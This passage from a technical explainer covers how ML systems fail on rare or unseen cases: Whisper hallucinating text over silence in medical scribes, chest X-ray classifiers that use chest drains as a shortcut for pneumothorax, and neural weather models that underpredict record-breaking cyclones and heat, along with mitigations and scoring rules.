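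### Filtering suspicious text afterwards

OpenAI's software also has a built-in check that uses the model's estimated probability that the window contains no speech and the average log probability of the tokens it wrote. By default, the software discards the text only if the first score is above 0.6 and the second is below −1.

A common phrase can pass this check. Suppose the no-speech probability is 0.9, and Whisper writes "Thank you" in two pieces with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The average log probability is (ln 0.6 + ln 0.9) / 2 ≈ −0.31. This is well above −1, so the software keeps the text despite the high no-speech probability. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a program that companies use to run such models, offers neither threshold, so some developers don't have this check.

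Lists of known hallucinations have a similar weakness, because some hallucinated phrases are also common in real speech. Barański and colleagues removed common English phrases from their list to avoid deleting real speech, including "thank you", the most frequent hallucination. A hospital can safely delete "thanks for watching" from a medical letter, but deleting every "thank you" could remove words that someone actually said.

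Filtering out repeated text is risky with disordered speech, because the repetition may be a symptom. In *Large language model analysis of real-world phone calls*, a study of parkinsonism, researchers removed any phrase of three or more words that occurred at least four times in a row. This filter catches most loops, but it also deletes phrases that a patient really repeated that often.

### Training a recogniser to write nothing

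Developers can also train the model on audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts. Wang and colleagues did this with 105 hours of noise and music, adjusting only the three attention heads they had identified. The share of city-noise clips for which the model produced any text fell from 99.97% to 15.5%, while WER on clean audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. When they trained the whole decoder in the same way, the hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but WER rose to 100%, as it would if the model never produced any text.

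In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reduced large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% without retraining the model. They altered the encoder's activations during transcription, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

Good results on audiobooks don't rule out damage to short or unusual utterances. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training data included non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, against 89.9% for large-v3. But when a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper tends to hallucinate, the Malay model recovered only 41.1% of them, against 69.8% for large-v3. The Malay model also wrote nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech.

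Zolkepli trained on both kinds of example, so that the model would learn to write "thank you for watching" when somebody says it but not over music. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips instead of 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without speech, most of which were chosen because large-v3 had failed on them. English WER also rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and the average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. Developers therefore need to test silence and quiet speech together, in every language the program supports.

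### Medical transcription

Hospitals were already using Whisper-based tools when these problems became widely known. The Associated Press investigation *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using one from the company Nabla. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper for important decisions. Schellmann also worked on *Careless Whisper*, so the article does not independently confirm that study.

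In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Raison and Humeau replied that Nabla had trained its own model, based on Whisper, with 7,000 hours of annotated medical conversations. In *Assessing the reliability of Nabla’s speech-to-text engine*, they called this model immune to the errors on the 187 segments from *Careless Whisper*. That is weak evidence, since OpenAI's service had already stopped hallucinating on 175 of those segments by December 2023. A convincing test would use new recordings of consultations, with their pauses left in.

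In these tools, often called AI scribes, a language model usually then turns the transcript into a note. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the noisy transcript has a patient with an aching ankle discussing blood in the stool and taking metformin, a diabetes drug. The language model cannot detect from the text alone that nobody said this, and the note looks as tidy as any other.

The second stage can also invent things, so tests of complete scribes are hard to interpret. According to Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026), the auditor general of Ontario found that nine of 20 scribes approved by the province invented patient information in tests with simulated consultations. The article doesn't report whether the invented information came from the recogniser or the language model.

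To find out, someone has to compare the note with the transcript and the transcript with the recording. Burke and Schellmann reported that Nabla's tool erased the recording, for what the company called data safety reasons, and that doctors had to edit and approve each note. Keeping medical conversations creates a privacy risk, but a clinic could keep the audio until the doctor has signed the note, and link each sentence to the matching few seconds. A doctor who doubts the remark about metformin could then play that passage and hear only noise. Without the recording, the doctor has to rely on memory, perhaps after seeing thirty patients that day.

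## Rare forms of a disease in X-ray classifiers

X-ray classifiers often fail on images in which a radiologist can see the disease. Unlike a silent recording given to a speech recogniser, these images contain the information needed for a correct answer. The disease may take a form that the training data covered poorly, or the classifier may have relied on something else in the picture that usually accompanies the disease.

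Developers normally train an X-ray classifier with one label per disease. The label "lung cancer" then covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge, and nobody records which kind each image shows. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). The data contain subgroups without labels of their own, and a classifier can do badly on one of them without anyone noticing.

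### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The main example is pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung partly or completely collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A patient with a drain is already being treated, so a classifier is most useful for patients without one.

The researchers tested a public copy of CheXNet, a neural network trained on CXR-14. This dataset contains 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's errors and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked the drains in the test set so that the team could score pneumothoraces with and without drains separately.

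The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The last column shows how many cases the network finds if it also raises a false alarm on half of the images without pneumothorax.

| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Cases found |
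|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% |

About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so treated patients largely determined the overall AUC of 0.87. A hospital that saw only this figure would expect far too much of the network on untreated patients, for whom the AUC was 0.77. (If all three AUCs used the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91. The researchers may have used different comparison images for each group.)

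At 20%, patients without drains are not rare, and other results in the same paper show that rarity only partly explains poor performance. A hip fracture classifier had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found only 91.1% of the cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone and made up 13% of the total, and 90.0% of the subtle fractures, which made up 6%. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Degenerative joint disease is harder to see than metal, and the original labels had marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal.

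To isolate the effect of frequency, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed three quarters of the dolphin images from the training data of a classifier for everyday photographs. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%.

### Tests of newer medical models

Other studies have also found that classifiers detect pneumothorax better when the patient has a chest drain. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a newly trained classifier had an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without, and the difference was in the same direction in two collections of X-rays. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet on patients lying down. CheXNet did poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when there was no drain, and improved as the share of patients with drains rose.

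Many recent systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and then adapted to a particular task. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six such models that had learned from X-rays paired with text. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1, five of the six scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher at detecting pneumothorax when the X-ray showed a chest drain. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than guessing at detecting pneumothorax overall, so its result is little evidence of robustness.

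*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) provides the most telling comparison because it separates the effect of the drain from the size of the pneumothorax. The study tested eight foundation models on the quarter of cases with the smallest pneumothoraces, 457 with a drain and 138 without. When only a final layer was trained on top of each unchanged model, MedImageInsight found 96.7% of the small pneumothoraces with a drain and MedSigLIP found 95.6%, but all eight models did no better than guessing on those without a drain. After further training of the whole network, MedImageInsight found 72.0% of the cases without a drain. Ark+ found only 58.6%, although it had the best overall AUC of all the models, at 0.964.

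Untreated pneumothoraces may be harder to see than treated ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that this may have exaggerated their result, since radiologists also often miss small pneumothoraces. But Li and colleagues compared small cases with small cases, and they also had networks outline the pneumothorax. The best network's overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.248 with a drain and 0.308 without. The drain therefore didn't make the pneumothorax easier to locate, although it made the images much easier to classify.

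There is at least one contrary result. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, a study on the website of the medical AI company Harrison.ai, reports an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a dangerous form in which pressure builds up in the chest. The network was not clearly worse in any of the subgroups examined, but the study counted only AUC differences of more than 0.05 as clinically significant. An AUC of 0.981 means that the network puts 1.9% of pairs in the wrong order. In a subgroup with an AUC of 0.931, it would get 6.9% wrong, more than three times as many, and the difference would still not count as significant. The result still suggests that thorough training can prevent a gap as large as CheXNet's.

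The problem also occurs in mammography. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that the classifiers it tested were more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age.

### How a drain can stand in for the disease

Training adjusts the weights in small steps that each lower the average loss on a batch of images. A subgroup's contribution to each step is its share of the batch times its own gradient, which gives the direction that would reduce its loss fastest. If eight of ten pneumothoraces in a batch have drains, the network can reduce its loss on those eight by learning to link drains to pneumothorax. It needs to find the faint line at the edge of the collapsed lung only for the other two. The drain, a large, bright tube,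 is presumably also the easier feature to learn.

The data that Li and colleagues used show how far such a rule can go. Half of their 4,758 images showed a pneumothorax.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Drain | 1,753 | 266 |
| No drain | 626 | 2,113 |

A program that looked only for a drain would be right on 1,753 + 2,113 = 3,866 images, or 81%, but it would miss all 626 patients with an undrained pneumothorax.

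A cue like this causes both false negatives and false positives. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) measured how confident MedCLIP, one of the six models in the earlier comparison, was that an image showed a pneumothorax. Among images without a pneumothorax, its confidence was higher if a drain was present. Such a model could therefore keep producing false positives after successful treatment until the drain is removed.

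Differences in how often patients have chest drains can also look like a sex bias. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) confirmed this gap on data with the natural mix of X-rays with and without drains, but found no significant gap once drains were equally common in both sexes. Collecting more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex, with the same mix of drains, might have done little to close the gap.

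Several teams have tried to make the network rely on the lung instead of the drain. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, isolated the lungs in the image and then examined the small patches most likely to contain a pneumothorax. They report comparable performance on images with and without drains. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, trained on images with the relevant areas marked, for the same purpose. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* left out all images with drains and reached an AUC above 0.94. These approaches require somebody to know that drains are the problem, and marking images takes a radiologist's time.

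### Why rare cases may have to be memorised

Removing a misleading cue doesn't help much with a form of disease that occurs only once in the training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a network must memorise many such examples to reach the lowest possible error, even though memorisation is usually considered a fault.

The argument assumes long-tailed data, in which a few subgroups are common and a great many are rare. Suppose a training set has 50,000 images. A subgroup that makes up one in 50,000 cases will appear about once in training and at the same rate in use, so learning its label is worthwhile. A subgroup that makes up one in five million may also appear once, by luck, but learning its label is almost useless. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of subgroup. Because there are many of the first kind, the network does best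 by learning the labels of both.

Feldman measures memorisation by comparing networks trained with and without the example in question:

mem(i) = P(label yᵢ for image xᵢ, trained with i) − P(label yᵢ for image xᵢ, trained without i)

If 95% of networks give the recorded label when the example is in the training data and 20% do so when it isn't, the score is 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when its score is above a fixed value such as 0.5.

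Failing to memorise can add substantially to a network's error. Consider a numerical example with 50,000 training images and 50,000 subgroups, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do. About 17% of the images, or 8,500, are then the only training image from their subgroup. Each of these that the network fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error on new images. A network that guesses their labels among ten equally common classes gets about 7,650 wrong, which adds 7,650 × 0.47/50,000 ≈ 7 percentage points to a lowest possible error of about 15%.

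This mathematical model assumes that a network often can't predict a rare subgroup's label from the rest of the data. Feldman and Zhang tested the idea on real networks in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Retraining a network without each example in turn would take far too long, so they developed a faster way to estimate how much each training example affects the result on each test example. Some of the memorised examples were outliers or had wrong labels, but others significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is still unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets,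 and memorisation can do harm when many labels are wrong.

The theory affects how a hospital should clean its training data. As the review *SoK* (2023) points out, a mislabelled image and a useful example of a rare disease are statistically indistinguishable during training. A team that automatically deletes every image that is hard for the network to fit will delete some of both, so a radiologist should look at those images first.

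Privacy protection similarly reduces accuracy. Differentially private training limits how much any single patient's record can influence the network, which also limits memorisation. Feldman cites an experiment in which this training lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, and argues that such losses can be disproportionately large for rarer subgroups.

### Finding the subgroups

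Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find a subgroup on which a classifier fails.

The most direct way to test a classifier on subgroups is to list them in advance and label them in the test data, which is called schema completion. Hospital records already supply part of such a list. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) compared patients by sex, age, ethnicity, scanner manufacturer and whether they were staying in hospital, and found that its models did 5% worse on outpatients. But a list omits subgroups that nobody thought of, and a new treatment can make it out of date. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always follow the categories in the records. For example, CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, has no labels for drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a separate network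 to find them and discarded every image for which that network's prediction was uncertain.

A second approach is to have an expert look through the errors for something they have in common, which is how the radiologist found the drains. This takes less labelling, because the team only has to measure the subgroups that look suspicious. But the expert may not recognise the pattern if a rare disease accounts for only two or three errors among hundreds.

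Developers can also search automatically by clustering the network's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each image just before its final answer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means, which divides the images into k groups so that each image is close to the average of its group. They tried two to five groups and looked for pairs of groups with very different error rates. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error group. A radiologist comparing the two groups would probably notice the difference quickly.

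The same method failed on the limb X-rays. Degenerative joint disease made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, a difference too small to notice. Clustering can only separate subgroups whose representations differ, and a network that has not learned to detect a faint sign of disease may represent patients with and without it almost identically.

One remedy is to cluster with a different network from the one under test. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared CLIP, a general image model, with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical data. Both exposed similar gaps in performance but grouped the patients differently. BiomedCLIP linked four of its 15 subgroups to lung diseases, while CLIP linked none. BiomedCLIP also found a group of older patients, but missed links with body mass index that CLIP had found. The paper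 recommends combining several models. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) likewise found that automatic discovery can expose systematic gaps, though checking the groups it finds remains difficult. A doctor still has to judge whether each group is medically meaningful.

### Training for the worst subgroup

Once developers know the subgroups, they can change what training tries to achieve. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever subgroup is doing worst:

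L_DRO(θ) = max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, g for a subgroup, and E[ℓ | g] for the average loss within that subgroup. Reweighting is a simpler alternative that gives each subgroup the same total weight, even if it has few images. Suppose 80% of the pneumothoraces have drains, and developers can choose among three networks with the following invented losses.

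| Network | Loss with drains | Loss without drains | Ordinary average | Equal weights | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | **0.22** | 0.475 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 | **0.35** | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |

Ordinary training selects network A, reweighting selects B, and Group DRO selects C. Network C does slightly better than B on untreated patients and much worse on treated ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a program that looks for untreated pneumothoraces. But if a network does badly on a small subgroup only because that subgroup's images are blurred, Group DRO can reduce accuracy on other subgroups for very little gain.

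During training, the procedure gives each subgroup a weight and increases the weight of the subgroup with the higher loss. If both weights start at 0.5 and the losses are those of network A, one update with a step size of 1 multiplies the weight by e^0.05 for patients with drains and by e^0.90 for those without. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.30 and 0.70, so the next step depends mainly on the untreated patients.

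Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that minimising the highest subgroup loss fails by itself in a large network. Such a network can fit every training image, so the loss is near zero in every subgroup, including the one with the highest loss. The network still does badly on new images from the weak subgroup. When they added strong regularisation, either by penalising large weights more than usual or by stopping training early, accuracy on the worst subgroup rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. Reweighting must have the same problem, because losses near zero stay near zero whatever their weights.

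This seems to conflict with Feldman's argument, since regularisation limits memorisation, but the two results probably concern different situations. If a training set contains only one patient with a particular disease, the network has little to learn from except that patient. Several hundred untreated pneumothoraces, however, share a visible sign, which a network may never learn if it memorises each case separately.

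Group DRO also needs a subgroup label for every training image, while later methods need fewer labels, according to *Beyond Metadata*. Of these, JTT gives more weight to training examples that a first network got wrong, and DFR retrains only the last layer. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that showing a network more examples of one weak subgroup can make it worse on others, so developers should check the other subgroups too, whichever method they use.

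### Referring uncertain cases to a doctor

A classifier that remains weak on some patients could at least pass its doubtful cases to a doctor. In the usual arrangement, it answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, define the confidence of a two-way classifier as

c = ½ · ln(p / (1 − p))

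where p is the probability it gives to its own answer. At p = 0.5 the confidence is 0, and at p = 0.9 it is about 1.1. A higher threshold reduces the coverage, which is the share of cases the classifier answers, and normally raises its accuracy on those cases.

The researchers tested this on five data sets known to contain a misleading cue. One consisted of 156,848 chest X-rays, on which the classifier had to detect fluid around the lung and the misleading cue was the presence of tubes and other devices. Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as coverage fell, but the subgroup with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing. On the X-rays, that subgroup's accuracy rose and then fell. On celebrity photographs, which the classifier had to sort by hair colour, it fell throughout. On a language task, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst subgroup and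 from 77% to 95% in the second worst.

An invented example with 1,000 pneumothorax patients shows how the average can improve while one group's accuracy falls.

| | With a drain | Without a drain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct without a threshold | 760 (95%) | 80 (40%) | 840 (84%) |
| Answered with a threshold | 606 | 80 | 686 |
| Correct among those answered | 600 (99%) | 20 (25%) | 620 (90%) |

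The classifier has learned to associate the absence of a chest drain with the absence of pneumothorax, so its confidence is high when it misses the disease in an untreated patient. Its confidence is lower when a faint sign of the disease contradicts this association, and these are the cases it may classify correctly. The confidence threshold therefore removes three quarters of its correct answers on untreated patients but only half of its errors.

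Jones and colleagues prove that a higher confidence threshold raises accuracy in subgroups that start above 50% and lowers it in those that start below, provided that the confidences in a subgroup follow a symmetric distribution of a common type, such as a bell curve, when the confidence of wrong predictions is counted as negative. The worst X-ray subgroup started above 50%, but its distribution was lopsided, with too many confident errors for this rule to apply.

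Referral can still help despite this finding, because a threshold never creates an error. In the example, it reduces the number of missed untreated patients from 120 to 60, provided that a doctor correctly reads the 120 images it refers. Patients without drains are better off as a group, even though the program's remaining answers for them are less reliable. Jones and colleagues looked only at accuracy on the answered cases and left the burden of referral and the differences in coverage between groups to future work.

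Abstention also works much better if the classifier is already about equally accurate on all subgroups. With networks trained by Group DRO, accuracy in the worst subgroup rose consistently as coverage fell, although on the X-rays it rose a little less than it would have if the referrals had been spread evenly over the subgroups. Only training requires subgroup labels, so the hospital can use such a network without knowing a patient's subgroup.

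Before relying on referral, a hospital should measure accuracy and coverage for untreated patients at the threshold it intends to use. It may have to choose that threshold using its own images. Sourget and colleagues found all six of their models overconfident, and three of them gave probabilities close to 0.5 for every image, so with those three a threshold of 0.9 would send every patient to a doctor. Referral also cannot catch a pneumothorax that the program confidently reports as absent. If the program only sorts the queue, a doctor will still see the images it confidently reports as negative, but perhaps hours later. If it clears them without a doctor, the hospital should have a radiologist regularly read a random sample of them, particularly those without a drain.

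## Weather models and cyclones stronger than their training data

The X-ray training data included some untreated pneumothoraces, though they were a minority. A weather service, by contrast, may have to forecast a cyclone stronger than any in its network's training data. Such a storm is outside the training distribution but inside the intended domain, because people most need a forecast when a storm exceeds the previous record.

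Most neural weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network receives temperature, wind, pressure and other variables on a global grid and typically predicts them six hours ahead. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days. A physics-based model calculates the next state from equations for the motion of air. Those equations do not change when weather exceeds a historical record, as *Beyond the record* (2026) points out, whereas a network has only a few decades of examples to learn from. But once trained, a neural model runs thousands of times faster than a physics-based one.

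### Removing the strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested directly what happens when the strong storms are missing. They used FourCastNet, an early neural weather model, and measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. From the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 they made five training sets:

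- all the data;
- the data without any moment at which pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed the Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data;
- the data without a random quarter, but with all the strong cyclones;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set and tested them on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, which corresponds roughly to Category 5, the top of the scale. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

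One of these storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. In almost all forecasts from networks whose training data included strong cyclones, the pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Lee would first weaken, and their predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. They predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in their output indicated an error.

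The other storms followed the same pattern. If the forecast began a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, these networks predicted some strengthening, which slowed sharply near that value. If it began a day after, they predicted that the storm would weaken back towards the range in their training data. Networks trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the failure.

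The failure didn't show up in the usual scores either. All three kinds of network were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones. They predicted similar tracks even for the strongest storms, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

### Learning from another ocean

Removing strong storms from only one ocean basin did much less harm. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still predicted that every test storm there would strengthen, and many of their predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. On three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full dataset. Networks trained without strong Atlantic storms also performed fairly well, but less data had been removed from their training set, because the Atlantic accounted for only 9% of the strong-cyclone data and the western Pacific for 51%.

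The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help the networks with strong tropical cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, so the relationship between wind and pressure differs. FourCastNet seems able to transfer what it learned from storms in one place to storms in another, as long as they work in the same way.

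*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* uses "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Dubai's rainfall in April 2024 was unprecedented there, yet GraphCast, a neural model from Google DeepMind, predicted it well, probably because similar events had occurred elsewhere and the rainfall was therefore not entirely new to the network.

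Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme, though they expect the result to extend to other models. Their test is also harsh, because networks trained without cyclones above Category 2 had to forecast Category 5 storms, while the next real record may exceed the strongest known storm by much less. But the comparison is unusually clean, because the networks differed only in their training data and random starting weights.

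### Records for heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar weakness in existing models by comparing GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Over land, excluding Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

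On all the data for 2020, the neural models generally had smaller errors than HRES, although Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. On record-breaking events, HRES did better than all of them at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). The results for 2018 were similar.

The neural models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. If the old record is 38 °C and a model never forecasts much more than that, its error is about one degree when the temperature reaches 39 °C and about four when it reaches 42 °C. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap. HRES also underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but by much less. The neural models tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement between several of them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

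These records are closer to the training data than the cyclones in the removal experiment. A warm day in January can break the January record in a place where the training data include far hotter days in July. One heatwave also counts many times, once for each grid cell and time at which it breaks a record. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, so some of the records from 2020 may not have been records relative to its training data.

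### Why squared error flattens extremes

There is another explanation for forecasts that are too mild. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If a is the forecast and Y the wind that actually occurs, the expected squared error is

E[(a − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (a − E[Y])²

The first term, the variance of Y, doesn't depend on the forecast. The second term is zero when a equals the average outcome, so training pushes the network's forecast towards that average.

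Suppose that, given everything known today, a cyclone has a 10% chance of reaching 70 m/s and a 90% chance of staying at 30 m/s. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 30 = 34 m/s, with an error of 144, against 160 for a forecast of 30 and 1,440 for a forecast of 70. But 34 m/s matches neither outcome. It is barely hurricane strength, while Category 5 begins at about 70 m/s. A network trained to minimize squared error would issue the same forecast even if it had seen hundreds of 70 m/s storms and estimated their probability perfectly.

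The same averaging blurs weather maps. If a storm could pass either north or south of an island, the average map shows moderate wind on both sides instead of a violent storm on one.

HRES is a single simulation of one possible course of the weather, so it doesn't average in this way. Its advantage in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues could therefore come from the networks' smoothing, their failure to extrapolate, or both. The cyclone-removal experiment separates these causes better, because all the networks had the same training objective. In the record tests, HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times, when little is uncertain and smoothing should matter least, so smoothing alone fits this result poorly.

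### Forecasting several possible outcomes

Probabilistic neural models avoid the averaging by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts of different possible outcomes. In the example, about five of 50 forecasts should show 70 m/s and the others 30 m/s. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts each forecast from random noise and turns it step by step into a plausible state of the atmosphere that fits the recent weather. Its successor, FGN (functional generative network), makes small random changes inside the network for each forecast.

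FGN's training objective is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the members are from the outcome. The second rewards spread, so the network does not improve its score by moving every member to the average. For a forecast with a single value, the score is the absolute error.

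A forecast with the correct probabilities, 90% for 30 m/s and 10% for 70 m/s, scores 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 if the wind stays at 30 m/s and 36 − 3.6 = 32.4 if it reaches 70. Its average score is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 32.4 = 3.6. A forecast of 34 m/s for every such storm averages 7.2.

An ensemble also has to be large enough to contain rare outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 200, a perfect ensemble of 50 members misses it 78% of the time, whereas one of 1,000 members contains it five times on average. Neural models are fast enough to make the larger ensemble practical. But probabilistic models are trained on the same historical data as other neural models, and Zhang and colleagues expected them to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather.

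### The forecaster's dilemma

Newspapers usually judge forecasts after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that if people check forecasts only after catastrophes, a forecaster does best by always predicting one. The cyclone example shows how this affects the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

| Forecast for every such storm | Average score, all storms | Average score, only storms that reach 70 m/s |
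|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 4.0 | 40.0 |
| 34 m/s | 7.2 | 36.0 |
| 70 m/s | 36.0 | **0** |
| 10% chance of 70, 90% chance of 30 | **3.6** | 32.4 |

If one storm in ten reaches 70 m/s, a forecaster who always predicts 70 m/s would look perfect when evaluated only on those storms, but nine out of ten evacuations based on the forecasts would be unnecessary. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), selecting cases by outcome also makes forecasts look too mild, even when their stated probabilities are correct.

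A tester can avoid the problem by scoring every case with a proper scoring rule, such as the CRPS, which gives the best expected score when the forecaster states the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the wind will exceed 50 m/s, the tester can use the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. In the example, forecasting the true probability of 10% scores 0.09 on average, never warning scores 0.10 and always warning scores 0.90.

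To concentrate on extremes, a tester can use the threshold-weighted CRPS:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) · (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The tester has to fix a threshold in advance. Setting the weight w(z) to 1 above the threshold and 0 below it makes the score depend only on the forecast for extreme values. The tester still scores every day, so false alarms count.

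Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran further checks. In one, they selected events by forecast instead of outcome, taking cases in which both HRES and GraphCast predicted a record. In another, they shifted the forecasts up or down and compared precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. HRES did better in both checks. The second addresses the complaint about smoothing better, because raising all of GraphCast's forecasts should offset some of the flattening.

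### A reply with probabilistic forecasts

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing a forecast of the average with a single simulation reveals little about which model is better, because they are different kinds of forecast. On record-breaking heat, HRES, a single simulation, forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time, and its error was much lower. Selecting only records favours the single simulation, even though both forecasts come from the same centre's physics.

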